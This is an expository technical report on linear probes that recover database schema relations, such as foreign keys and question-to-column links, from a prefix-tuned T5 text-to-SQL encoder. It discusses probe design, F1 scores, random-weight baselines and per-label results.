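# Linear probes for database relations in language-model encoders: what high F1 scores show and how they can mislead

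## What are linear probes and schema relations?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors contain. They keep the network's weights fixed while they train the probe. If the probe can predict a property of new inputs from their vectors, the property is *decodable* by that kind of probe, whether or not the network uses it.

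The probes in this report test for relations in a database, such as which column belongs to which table, or which word of a user's question refers to which column. A language model that translates questions into database queries has to get these relations right, but many of these models receive the database as a line of plain text, with no diagram of how its parts connect. In *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, Shao and Nakashole (2024) trained a linear probe on one such model and recovered many of the relations with high scores. How to interpret those scores depends a good deal on where the relation labels come from and what the score counts.

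### From a question to a query

A relational database keeps its data in tables with named columns. As Shin (2019), in *Encoding Database Schemas with Relation-Aware Self-Attention for Text-to-SQL Parsers*, explains, some columns are *primary keys*, which identify each row of their table, and some are *foreign keys*, which link rows to rows of another table. The tables, the columns and the keys that connect them make up the *schema*. Take a small invented database called "music":

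| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| singer | singer_id (primary key), name, country, age |
| concert | concert_id (primary key), name, year, singer_id (foreign key to singer.singer_id) |

Someone asks: "Show the name of every singer from France with a concert in 2014." In SQL, the standard language for querying such databases, this becomes:

```
SELECT singer.name
FROM singer JOIN concert ON singer.singer_id = concert.singer_id
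WHERE singer.country = 'France' AND concert.year = 2014
```

*Text-to-SQL* is the task of producing the query from the question and the schema. The task is difficult because the question does not clearly identify the columns the query needs. The query needs the columns "country" and "year", but neither word occurs in the question. The word "name" fits two columns, but only singer.name is correct. The query also needs singer_id to join the two tables, but nobody asking such a question would mention that column.

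Researchers mostly test on Spider, a human-labelled collection of questions and SQL queries from 2018. Its 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions use separate sets of databases. A text-to-SQL system, usually called a parser, therefore cannot rely on schemas memorised during training and has to take each new schema as part of its input.

For a language model, that input has to be text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *UnifiedSKG*, put 21 tasks on structured data into a common text format, and in their format the music example comes out roughly like this:

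```
Show the name of every singer from France with a concert in 2014. | music | singer : singer_id , name , country , age | concert : concert_id , name , year , singer_id
```

Vertical bars separate the question, the database name and the tables. A colon follows each table name, and commas separate the columns. In the Spider examples that Xie and colleagues print, nothing marks a column as a primary or foreign key, so the only sign of the foreign key in the music database is that the name singer_id appears twice.

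Other versions include more of the database. *RASAT* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) inserts a cell value after its column when the value matches words in the question, so "country" would become "country [ France ]". *DocuT5* (2022) adds the foreign keys as text, and its large model outscored the same model without them by 3.1%, which suggests that the plain line leaves out useful information.

The exact layout seems to matter less. Xie and colleagues measured the share of Spider questions for which a model's query matched the reference query. The share was 66.6% with the question first, 64.1% with the schema first, and 64.8% with the order of the schema reversed only at test time. Repeated runs of the standard set-up had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so either drop on Spider could be noise, but putting the question first also helped on the other tasks they tried.

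### Tokens, encoder and decoder

Most of this work uses T5, a language model that takes text as input and produces text as output. T5 first splits the input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so a single column name can occupy several positions in the input. Qi and colleagues give the example of a column called "amenid", which becomes two tokens, "amen" and "id".

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends only on the token. The *encoder*, the first half of the model, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted sum of information from all the tokens in the line, where the weights depend on the vectors. After the last layer there is still one vector per token, but the vector at "France" now depends on the whole line, so it could in principle carry the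 information that France goes with the column "country".

The second half, the *decoder*, produces the SQL one token at a time, and at each step it draws on the encoder's final vectors. Those vectors are its only access to the question and the schema, which makes them the natural place to look for relations. If the encoder has worked out that concert.singer_id points to singer.singer_id, some sign of it ought to be there. (The decoder might also do part of the work itself, from vectors that contain only the ingredients.)

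### Why parsers once received the relations ready-made

Relations connect *nodes*. A node is a question token, a table name or a column name, treated as a single item. A *schema link* is a relation between a question word and the table, column or cell value it refers to, and *schema linking* is the task of finding these links. A *schema-internal relation*, such as a foreign key, connects two schema items.

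Before large pretrained models became dominant, designers gave the parser both kinds of relation explicitly. Shin turned the schema into a graph, with a node for every table and column and a labelled edge between any two that were related, and fed the edge labels into the encoder. This parser reached 42.9% accuracy on Spider's development set, compared with 30.4% without the relation types. *RAT-SQL* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019) then extended the approach to the question by linking question words to the tables and columns whose names they matched.

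Wang and colleagues report that in all their experiments, the vectors produced by ordinary self-attention were insensitive to textual matches, even though the word "singer" in the question and the table name "singer" start from the same word vector. They tentatively suggested that self-attention mixes information from different positions, so that after a few layers the original identity of a word is hard to recover.

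Their remedy was a small change to the formula for attention. Ordinary self-attention computes a score for how much node *i* should draw on node *j*, from their vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. RAT-SQL adds a term for the known relation between the two:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q \,(x_j W_K + r_{ij})^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, *d* is the length of the vectors being compared, and $r_{ij}$ is a learned vector that represents the relation. All foreign-key pairs share one vector, and all exact name matches share another. The encoder also includes the relation vector in the information it passes from *j* to *i*. It can still attend to any pair, but it no longer has to infer the listed relations.

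These relations greatly improved the parser's score. Without value links, the parser averaged 55.1% on the development set over five training runs. The average fell to 40.4% when Wang and colleagues removed the links between question and schema, and to 35.6% when they removed the relations inside the schema. Adding links from cell values to columns raised it to 60.5%.

Later work suggests that these numbers are partly a product of RAT-SQL's design. *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (Gan, Chen and Purver, 2023) points out that the original RAT-SQL had separate encoders for questions, tables and columns. The word "singer" could therefore get one vector in the question and an unrelated one as a table name, with only the explicit link connecting them. Removing the name-match links from the original design lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 51.9%, but in a version with a single shared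 encoder, accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 58.4%. With a pretrained language model as the encoder, removing them made very little difference.

Parsers built on T5 usually aren't given any links. Xie and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter T5 on linearised schemas, and it matched the reference query for 71.8% of development questions, compared with 69.7% for RAT-SQL with the pretrained encoder BERT. The T5 model is far larger, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, but it does show that a parser can do well without the explicit relations. Qi and colleagues put relations back into T5, using the same kind of attention term, and improved the best execution accuracy on Spider (the share of queries that return the right result) from 75.1% to 75.5%.

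So either the pretrained encoder infers the relations from the text, or the model produces correct queries some other way. A probe for relations is meant to distinguish these two explanations, which query accuracy can't do.

### The RAT-SQL relations and their rules

Shao and Nakashole took their relation definitions from RAT-SQL. The inventory assigns a label to every ordered pair of nodes, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Grouped by kind, it looks like this:

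| Relation | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name match | Question words equal the full name of a table or column | "singer" and table singer |
| Partial name match | Question words form part of a longer name | "singer" and column singer_id |
| Cell value match | A question word occurs in the column, as a value or as a full word within one | "France" and column country |
| Foreign key (columns) | One column is a foreign key for the other | concert.singer_id and singer.singer_id |
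| Foreign key (tables) | One table has a foreign key into the other | concert and singer |
| Primary key | The column is the table's primary key | singer.singer_id and table singer |
| Membership | The column belongs to the table but is not its primary key | country and table singer |
| Same table | Both columns belong to one table | country and age |
| Distance | Both nodes are question words; the label is their offset, capped at two in either direction | "from" and "France" (offset 1) |
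| Identity | A table or column paired with itself | age and age |
| Default | No other relation holds | singer.age and concert.year |

Most relations have a separate label for each direction, since "x is a foreign key for y" differs from "y is a foreign key for x". Shin's earlier scheme had 25 labels. Wang and colleagues split each of the four that join question words to schema items into exact match, partial match and no match, which makes 33, and then added the value links. Most pairs in a real database have no special relation, so they get a default label, which records only the types of the two nodes, for instance that both are columns.

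A program labels each pair automatically. For name matches, it compares every run of one to five words in the question with the names in the schema. It labels the pair an exact match if the run equals a whole name, and a partial match if the run is only part of a name. Wang and colleagues first reduce words to their dictionary form, so "singers" would also match the table "singer". For cell values, the database engine searches the columns for the words of the question. *SADGA* (Cai et al., 2021), another parser of the same family, uses nearly the same definitions.

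In the music database, such rules can create wrong links and miss correct ones. The question word "name" gets exact-match links to both singer.name and concert.name, although the person asking means only the first. If a concert were called "Live in France", the word "France" would get a value link to concert.name. If the question said "artist" instead of "singer", the link to the singer table would disappear, though the meaning would be the same.

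The schema-internal labels are more reliable than the schema-link labels. Programs produce both, but the schema-internal labels come directly from the database's definition, which shows whether concert.singer_id is declared as a foreign key. For schema links, the program uses spelling to guess what a person meant.

### Logistic regression on a frozen encoder

Shao and Nakashole trace probing classifiers to papers from 2015 onwards, among them Arne Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015). In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked whether a translation network learns the grammar of the sentences it translates. Such a network trains on pairs of sentences without grammatical labels, so if a classifier can predict those labels from the network's vectors, the network has learned something about grammar. The probe for database relations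 applies the same reasoning to schemas.

The classifier in a linear probe is usually *logistic regression*. For a pair of nodes, let *x* be a vector built from the encoder's vectors for the two. If there is just one relation to detect, logistic regression computes the probability that it holds as

$$P(\text{relation} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The expression $w \cdot x$ multiplies each number in *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a learned constant. A large positive sum gives a probability near 1, a large negative one a probability near 0. With many possible labels, each label *r* gets its own weights $w_r$ and constant $b_r$, and the probabilities of all labels add up to 1:

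$$P(r \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot x + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{\,w_s \cdot x + b_s}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels of the training pairs more probable. For a new pair, the probe predicts the label with the highest probability. The probe is linear because the choice between any two labels depends only on a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, so the boundary between them is a flat surface. A linear probe can detect evidence that the vectors already contain in a simple form, but it has little ability to compute anything complex from them, which is why it is preferred to a more powerful classifier.

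Because the encoder is frozen, this training changes only the probe's weights and constants. If the encoder's weights could change too, training would push the relation into the vectors, and a good result would not show what they contained before. Freezing applies only while the probe is being trained, so the encoder may well have been trained on text-to-SQL earlier.

### Precision, recall and F1

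Suppose a probe labels 1,000 test pairs, of which 50 are foreign keys. A label's *support* is the number of test pairs it truly applies to, so the support for "foreign key" is 50. The probe predicts "foreign key" for 60 pairs and is right about 45 of them, so it raises 15 false alarms and misses 5 foreign keys.

*Precision* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, here 45 out of 60, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the real cases that the probe finds, 45 out of 50, or 0.90. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

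$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If 5% of pairs were foreign keys, a probe that labeled every pair a foreign key would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10.

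Plain accuracy would hide such failures, because the other 950 pairs count for most of the score. A probe that never labeled a pair "foreign key" would be 95% accurate but find no foreign keys. Shao and Nakashole report a similar result in practice. They tested a crude rule that selects the columns a query needs by checking whether their names appear word for word in the question. Fewer than a tenth of the columns are needed, and the rule was 94% accurate, but it found only 46% of the needed columns and its F1 was 0.60.

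The same measures can be turned on string matching as a source of schema links. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining the Role of Schema Linking in Text-to-SQL*, first linked Spider questions to their schemas with a matching program, then had three trained computer science students correct the result by hand. Treating the corrected version as the truth, they scored the program:

| Type of link | Precision | Recall | F1 |
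|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 0.682 | 0.897 | 0.775 |
| Table | 0.867 | 0.744 | 0.801 |
| Cell value | 0.997 | 0.845 | 0.915 |

Their program differed from RAT-SQL's. It took its cell values from the correct SQL query, which partly explains the near-perfect precision in the last row. Some of its misses were like the "artist" example, such as a question that said "altitude" when the column was called "elevation". Human correction eliminated almost a third of the column links it proposed. When a probe is trained on labels like these, its F1 measures how well it agrees with the matching program, including the program's mistakes.

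## How was a relation probe built for a text-to-SQL encoder?

In Shao and Nakashole's test, which they call *link prediction*, a probe receives the encoder's vectors for two nodes and chooses the relation between them from 40 labels. The result depends on which encoder they probed, how they combined the two vectors into one input, what classifier they trained and which pairs they gave it. The paper describes some of these choices only briefly, and it omits a detail about the random-weight encoder that affects the main comparison.

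### A prefix-tuned encoder

The encoder belongs to T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters and 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. The *UnifiedSKG* project had trained it to write SQL on Spider by *prefix-tuning*, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains only ten extra entries in each attention module. Every token can attend to these entries as if they were ten more tokens in the sequence. Shao and Nakashole chose this model over the stronger three-billion-parameter version because their other experiments needed a lot of computation. The tuned T5-large is a competent parser, reproducing the reference query for 66.9% of Spider's development questions.

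Prefix-tuning allows a clean comparison because the tuned and pretrained encoders have the same weights, apart from the prefix. If a probe scores higher on the tuned encoder, the difference must come from how the few learned prefix entries change what the tokens attend to.

### From two nodes to one input

T5 often splits a name into several tokens, so Shao and Nakashole first pool the vectors of a node's tokens into a single vector, though they don't say how. Averaging is common. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages the vectors of a word's pieces. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, keep only the first token's vector, which for the column "amenid" would mean keeping "amen" and dropping "id". Both methods use only the node's own tokens, so any information in the pooled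 vector for "country" that the column belongs to the singer table comes from the encoder.

The next step joins the two pooled vectors and adds their element-wise product:

$$x = [\,e_1;\; e_2;\; e_1 * e_2\,]$$

The semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end. Each number in $e_1 * e_2$ is the product of the numbers at the same position in $e_1$ and $e_2$. A T5-large vector has 1,024 numbers, so *x* has 3,072.

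Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, had already used this input for linear probes on pairs of words, and credited it to earlier work by Yonatan Belinkov. They used one probe to decide whether two words were related and another to name the relation between words known to be related. Link prediction combines these tasks, because its 40 labels include the default labels for unrelated pairs.

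Shao and Nakashole trained two kinds of classifier on *x*. The first is logistic regression, from the software library scikit-learn. They set C, which controls how strongly training penalises large weights, to the library's default of 1.0. With 40 labels, this probe learns about 123,000 weights and constants.

The other classifier is a two-layer neural network, which computes its 40 scores as

$$W_2\, g(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

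Here $W_1$ reduces the input to 64 numbers, the "hidden units". The function *g* leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, which makes the probe non-linear. The probe has about 199,000 parameters, not many more than the logistic regression, but it can combine its inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

### One pair for each relation

The music question from the previous section has 13 words, and its schema has two tables and eight columns. That makes 23 nodes and 529 ordered pairs, counting each node paired with itself. Only two of these pairs have a foreign-key label between columns, one in each direction. If a probe were trained on all the pairs, almost all of its training examples would have default labels.

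To even this out, Shao and Nakashole took one pair from each example for each label that appeared in it. They trained on pairs from Spider's training set and tested on pairs from its development set. The 40 labels have 14,753 test pairs in total. No label has more than 500, although the development set has 1,034 questions and every question contains neighbouring words. They seem to have tested on 500 of the questions, but they don't explain the number.

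Accuracy on these pairs therefore measures performance on an even mixture of relations, which is very different from the mixture in a real schema. The advantage is that a probe can't score well by always answering "no relation", because even the most common label accounts for only 3.4% of the test pairs.

### How accurate the probes were

Shao and Nakashole ran both classifiers on three encoders: the prefix-tuned one, the same T5 without the prefix, and a T5 with random weights. The table gives the share of pairs that each probe labelled correctly.

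| Encoder | Logistic regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuned T5 | 0.811 | 0.860 |
| Pretrained T5 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Random-weight T5 | 0.284 | 0.310 |

The probes are almost as accurate on the pretrained encoder as on the tuned one. Prefix-tuning adds 1.8 points with logistic regression and 2.0 with the network. Shao and Nakashole conclude that it improves the model's grasp of relations, and both probes do show a gain. But 1.8 points is only about 270 of the 14,753 pairs, and they report no spread over repeated runs. Most of what the probe can decode was there before the model learned to write SQL. The accuracy of 0.811 is therefore weak evidence that text-to-SQL training taught the encoder about schemas, and better evidence that general pretraining produces vectors from which these relations can be predicted.

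On the tuned encoder, the two-layer network makes about a quarter fewer errors than the linear probe. So the vectors contain some evidence about relations that a small network can extract but a weighted sum can't. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the extra accuracy comes from the vectors and how much comes from the stronger probe learning the task by itself.

Overall accuracy also hides large differences between labels. With logistic regression on the tuned encoder, F1 ranges from about 0.50 to 0.995.

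### What the random-weight encoder rules out

Shao and Nakashole take the low scores in the last row as confirmation that the high ones don't merely result from overfitting noise in high dimensions. That seems right, though the separate test databases already give some protection against overfitting. The random-weight baseline is more useful as a check on the architecture. Self-attention with random weights still mixes information between tokens, and a probe might conceivably recover relations from that mixture, but here it recovered very few.

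Suppose a probe could detect only whether each node was a question word, a table or a column. Each pair of nodes would fall into one of nine combinations, such as column and table, and the probe could always predict the most common label for that combination. Based on the published label counts, it would be right on 4,500 of the 14,753 pairs, or 30.5%. Both random-weight scores are close to this. So the random encoder may give the probe little more than the types of the two nodes, and 0.305 is a fairer baseline than 0.034 for judging the other scores.

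The gap between 0.284 and 0.811 is large for this field. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's vectors into interpretable parts, and found that in many settings the usual quality scores were similar for trained and random models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained a simple probe on a fully randomised BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, and it did better than chance. The paper recommends treating the randomised network as a null hypothesis that a finding has to beat before anyone interprets it, and the relation probe beats it easily.

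But passing it doesn't show that the trained encoder represents relations, because a random encoder also loses information about the words themselves. In a companion test, Shao and Nakashole trained a decoder to reconstruct a node's name from its encoder vectors. It got 96.5% of names exactly right with the tuned encoder, 97.1% with the pretrained one and 49.2% with the random one. (The main text describes this decoder as randomly initialised, but according to the appendix it started from T5's pretrained weights.) A probe on the trained encoder might do better simply because the two nodes' words are easier to recover from its vectors, and the probe can infer the likely relation from them.

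### Were the word embeddings random too?

A model's *embeddings*, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, are also learned weights. Shao and Nakashole don't say whether their random T5 had random embeddings or kept the trained ones. They were probably random, because a T5 model created from scratch in the usual software would have random embeddings.

Identical words start from identical embeddings whether or not the random T5 kept the trained embeddings. Trained embeddings also capture similarities between different words, such as "singer" and "singers" or "nation" and "country". If the random T5 kept them, the 53-point gap measures what the trained layers contribute beyond those similarities. If it didn't, the gap combines what the embeddings and the layers learned, and we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

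Other researchers state which version of the untrained model they used. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) specifies that its untrained models keep the trained input embeddings and randomise only the parameters inside the layers. Heap and colleagues ran both versions and a third that used the model's weights from before training. They found that models whose random weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance behaved more like the trained model than this third version did.

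Information in the embeddings can survive random layers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in copies with randomized layers. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the randomized copies 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the copies' above-chance scores to similarity between input embeddings that passes through the random layers.

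Probing the embeddings directly is the cleanest way to separate their contribution from that of the layers above. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) did this for ELMo, an older language model, in *What do you learn from context?*. Averaged over their tasks, a probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors reached an F1 of 75.4 and a probe on the full model reached 84.4, so most of the full model's score was available without any context. A version that kept the word vectors but randomised everything above them scored significantly higher than the word vectors alone, though the learned weights still accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement over the word vectors. The random-weight score alone would not have shown how much was available without context. Shao and Nakashole's table has no row for T5's embeddings, so the same comparison can't be made from it.

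### Why the input contains a product

A simpler probe would use only the two vectors, $[e_1; e_2]$, and leave out the product. But a linear function of that input cannot express "these two match". To see why, suppose that a node's vector had just one number, +1 for the word "singer" and −1 for the word "concert". A question word and a table name can then meet in four ways:

| | Table singer (+1) | Table concert (−1) |
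|---|---|---|
| Question word "singer" (+1) | match | no match |
| Question word "concert" (−1) | no match | match |

A linear probe gives a pair (*x*, *y*) the score $s(x, y) = ux + vy + b$, and predicts a match if the score is positive. The two matches get the scores $u + v + b$ and $-u - v + b$, and the two mismatches get $u - v + b$ and $-u + v + b$. The scores add up to $2b$ in both cases. The probe can get both matches right only if *b* is positive, and both mismatches right only if *b* is zero or negative, so no choice of *u*, *v* and *b* classifies all four pairs correctly.

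Longer vectors don't help. A score of this kind gives each node a fixed number of points, whatever its partner is. For any two vectors *a* and *c*, it follows that

$$s(a,a) + s(c,c) = s(a,c) + s(c,a)$$

so the matches can't all score higher than the mismatches.

The product removes the obstacle. In the example, *xy* is +1 for both matches and −1 for both mismatches, so the score $s = xy$ gets all four pairs right. With real vectors, the product adds this term to the score of a relation:

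$$w_3 \cdot (e_1 * e_2) = \sum_k w_{3,k}\, e_{1,k}\, e_{2,k}$$

If all the weights $w_{3,k}$ are equal, the product term is proportional to the ordinary dot product, which tends to be large when two vectors point the same way. Learning the weights lets the probe emphasise the dimensions that matter for a given relation and ignore the rest. However, the product term only compares each dimension of one vector with the same dimension of the other. If the encoder records a property of a question word in dimension 5 and the corresponding property of a column in dimension 9, the term misses the connection.

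Even without the product term, a linear probe could often guess right by adding up two separate clues. The vector for the question word "singer" might record, from the context, that the word matches *some* table, and the vector for the singer table might record that *some* word matches it. This method would fail on a question that mentions both singers and concerts, because both words have a match and the probe must identify which table goes with which word. The product term allows the probe to compare the word with the table but doesn't force it to, and a good score alone doesn't show which method the probe used.

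### Where direction comes from

The product is symmetric, so $e_1 * e_2$ and $e_2 * e_1$ are the same. If a relation has a direction, the probe has to get that direction from the other two parts of the input.

For 26 of the 40 labels, the probe can easily infer the order of the two nodes from their types. These labels describe 13 relations between nodes of different types, each in both orders, such as question word to table and table to question word. Only eight labels involve a direction between nodes of the same type. They cover foreign keys between columns, foreign keys between tables, and offsets between question words.

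Take two columns *x* and *y*, where *x* is a foreign key for *y*. Let $D(x, y)$ be the probe's score for "forward" minus its score for "backward". The probe has to make $D(x, y)$ positive and, when the same columns come in the opposite order, $D(y, x)$ negative. The product and the constants are the same in both, so they cancel:

$$D(x,y) - D(y,x) = g \cdot (x - y)$$

where *g* is a single vector made up of learned weights. To be right in both orders, the probe therefore needs $g \cdot x$ to be greater than $g \cdot y$. In other words, there has to be one scale on which every foreign-key column ranks above the column it points to.

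Real schemas often make such a scale possible, since a foreign key usually points to a primary key. The encoder only needs to mark some columns as foreign keys and others as primary keys. The direction part of the score doesn't require the vector for concert.singer_id to encode that it points to singer.singer_id in particular. The probe could not represent a relation that ran in a circle, from *x* to *y*, from *y* to *z* and from *z* back to *x*, because no scale can put each of the three above the next.

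For question words, the scale would have to be position in the sentence, where neighbouring words are close together. A probe that identified neighbours perfectly but chose their order at random would get an F1 of 0.5 in each direction, which is about what the T5 probe gets for neighbouring words.

### Other ways to probe a pair

Researchers have built probes for pairs in several other forms, and each puts different limits on the relations it can find. Tenney and colleagues introduced the *edge probe*, which takes two stretches of text, pools each into a vector with learned weights, and feeds the two vectors into a small network:

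$$P(r \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(W_2\, g(W_1 [x; y])\big)$$

The function σ turns each score into a separate probability, so a pair can have several labels at once, whereas the T5 probe assigns only one. The edge probe has no product term because a hidden layer can compute the comparison. In the example with +1 and −1, one hidden unit can compute $x + y$ and another $-x - y$, with negative results set to zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With enough hidden units, the edge probe can approximate almost any relation between the two vectors, directed or not.

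That freedom makes a high score harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

The *bilinear probe* is more restricted. It puts a learned matrix between the two vectors:

$$s_r(x, y) = x^\top M_r\, y = \sum_{k,l} M_{r,kl}\, x_k\, y_l$$

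The bilinear form $x^\top M_r\, y$ compares every dimension of one vector with every dimension of the other. The product term of the T5 probe is the special case in which $M_r$ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The full matrix can represent a relation's direction, since $x^\top M_r\, y$ and $y^\top M_r\, x$ can differ, and it can even represent cyclic relations. However, for T5-large, each relation would need about a million weights, compared with about 3,000 in the logistic regression. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. It was right for 89.0% of words, while networks with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%.

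A more recent example shows how much the form can matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained small language models on invented family facts, such as who is whose husband or daughter. Some of these models learned to infer facts that the training data contained only in reverse, for example a father from a son. The researchers took the vectors of two family members in one such model and tried three kinds of probe:

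- The bilinear probe scored pairs by $s^\top M_r\, o$, with *s* for the first person and *o* for the second.
- A translation probe assumed that each relation adds a fixed vector, so that $s + v_r \approx o$.
- A linear-map probe assumed that $W_r s + b_r \approx o$, with the matrix estimated from the model's own computation instead of trained, and *o* taken from the last layer.

In the middle layers, the bilinear probe peaked above 95%, while the other two stayed near or below the baseline of one third. A researcher using only the translation probe would have concluded that the model hardly represented family relations. Kim and colleagues also tested direction by transposing the matrices (swapping their rows and columns). The transposed matrix for "husband" should pick out wives, because $s^\top M_r\, o$ equals $o^\top M_r^\top s$. This kind of test supported the bilinear form in the model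 that could infer reversed facts.

The *structural probe*, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, looks for distances. As *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) sets out, it learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree:

$$d_B(x, y)^2 = \lVert B(x - y) \rVert^2 = x^\top M x + y^\top M y - 2\, x^\top M y, \qquad M = B^\top B$$

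The last term is a bilinear score, but its matrix *M* is always symmetric. The distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x*, so the probe cannot express direction. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) notes that, in grammar, the distance shows which two words are linked but not which one is the head. Hewitt and Manning addressed this with a second probe that estimates each word's depth in the tree as $\lVert Bx \rVert^2$. Depth ranks the words, much like the scale that the T5 probe needs for foreign keys. A single distance also cannot represent a relation's type, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) observes before proposing its Polar Probe.

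Distances suit some database relations better than others, because two columns that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. That fits "same table", since two columns that share a table with a third also share it with each other. It fits name matches less well. The question word "name" matches both singer.name and concert.name, and a distance probe that places the word close to both columns must also keep the columns fairly close together. Even so, *Proton* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2022) used a distance-based probe for schema linking. It measured Poincaré distance, which belongs to a curved space that suits tree-like structures, and passed the relations it found to a graph-based parser.

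| Probe | Score for a pair | Can express a match? | Can express direction between like nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, vectors only | $u \cdot x + v \cdot y + b$ | No | Only as a ranking |
| Linear, with product | $u \cdot x + v \cdot y + w \cdot (x * y) + b$ | Yes, dimension by dimension | Only as a ranking |
| Edge probe | small network on $[x; y]$ | Yes | Yes |
| Bilinear | $x^\top M y$ | Yes | Yes |
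| Structural | $\lVert B(x-y) \rVert^2$ | Yes, as closeness | No |

According to Liu and colleagues, a low score from a probe like these can mean either that the vectors lack the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it. In one of their tests, a linear probe on ELMo had to name the grammatical phrase three levels above a word, and scored 67.5. A network with one hidden layer scored 78.8 on the same vectors, so the linear probe's weakness explains at least part of its lower score. A weak probe may also explain the lowest scores among the T5 relations, especially for relations that depend on direction.

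## What does a relation's F1 score tell you?

Shao and Nakashole report an overall accuracy of 0.811 for the linear probe, along with an F1 score for each of the 40 labels. Each F1 score depends on the test set as well as the probe, because the same probe would get a different score on a different mixture of pairs.

### Scores for the 40 labels

The table groups the labels by relation. A row with two scores covers two labels, one for each order of the nodes. The second column gives each label's support.

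| Relation | Test pairs per label | F1, tuned encoder | F1, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name match, word and column | 264 | 0.891, 0.892 | 0.867, 0.873 |
| Exact name match, word and table | 199 | 0.947, 0.925 | 0.930, 0.919 |
| Partial name match, word and column | 281 | 0.889, 0.902 | 0.841, 0.836 |
| Partial name match, word and table | 51 | 0.837, 0.832 | 0.820, 0.844 |
| Number, word and column | 81 | 0.970, 0.953 | 0.941, 0.928 |
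| Time, word and column | 15 | 0.889, 0.889 | 0.750, 0.769 |
| Cell value match, word and column | 125 | 0.825, 0.769 | 0.741, 0.790 |
| No link, word and column | 500 | 0.910, 0.888 | 0.879, 0.860 |
| No link, word and table | 500 | 0.972, 0.964 | 0.955, 0.966 |
| Foreign key between columns | 471 | 0.899, 0.910 | 0.893, 0.903 |
| Primary key, column and table | 465 | 0.911, 0.886 | 0.867, 0.858 |
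| "Any table", column and table | 500 | 0.995, 0.989 | 0.998, 0.996 |
| Column paired with itself | 500 | 0.921 | 0.944 |
| Table paired with itself | 500 | 0.962 | 0.932 |
| Membership, column and table | 500 | 0.752, 0.754 | 0.725, 0.699 |
| No relation, column and table | 500 | 0.704, 0.673 | 0.655, 0.605 |
| Foreign key between tables | 439 | 0.668, 0.640 | 0.607, 0.637 |
| Two columns in the same table | 500 | 0.627 | 0.614 |
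| No relation, two columns | 500 | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| No relation, two tables | 471 | 0.561 | 0.557 |
| Question word paired with itself | 500 | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| Question words one position apart | 500 | 0.499, 0.516 | 0.513, 0.520 |
| Question words two or more apart | 500 | 0.779, 0.773 | 0.732, 0.737 |

The number and time labels appear to link a number in the question to any column that stores numbers or times. "Any table" appears to mark SQL's asterisk, which stands for all columns and belongs to no particular table.

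The first seven rows are schema links. On the tuned encoder, their 14 labels have an average F1 of 0.886. Most of these labels come from a program that compares spelling, which may partly explain why the probe predicts them so well.

Results for relations inside the schema are more mixed. The probe scores about 0.90 on primary keys and on foreign keys between columns, but it averages only 0.667 on nine other labels. These cover membership, columns in the same table, foreign keys between tables, and schema items with no relation to each other.

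Those nine labels apply to most of the pairs in an ordinary schema. The music database from the first section has two tables and eight columns, which make 100 ordered pairs. Of these, 84 have one of the nine labels, and the rest are keys between columns, primary keys and items paired with themselves. So if someone used the probe to reconstruct a whole schema, most of the pairs would have labels that are hard for it to predict.

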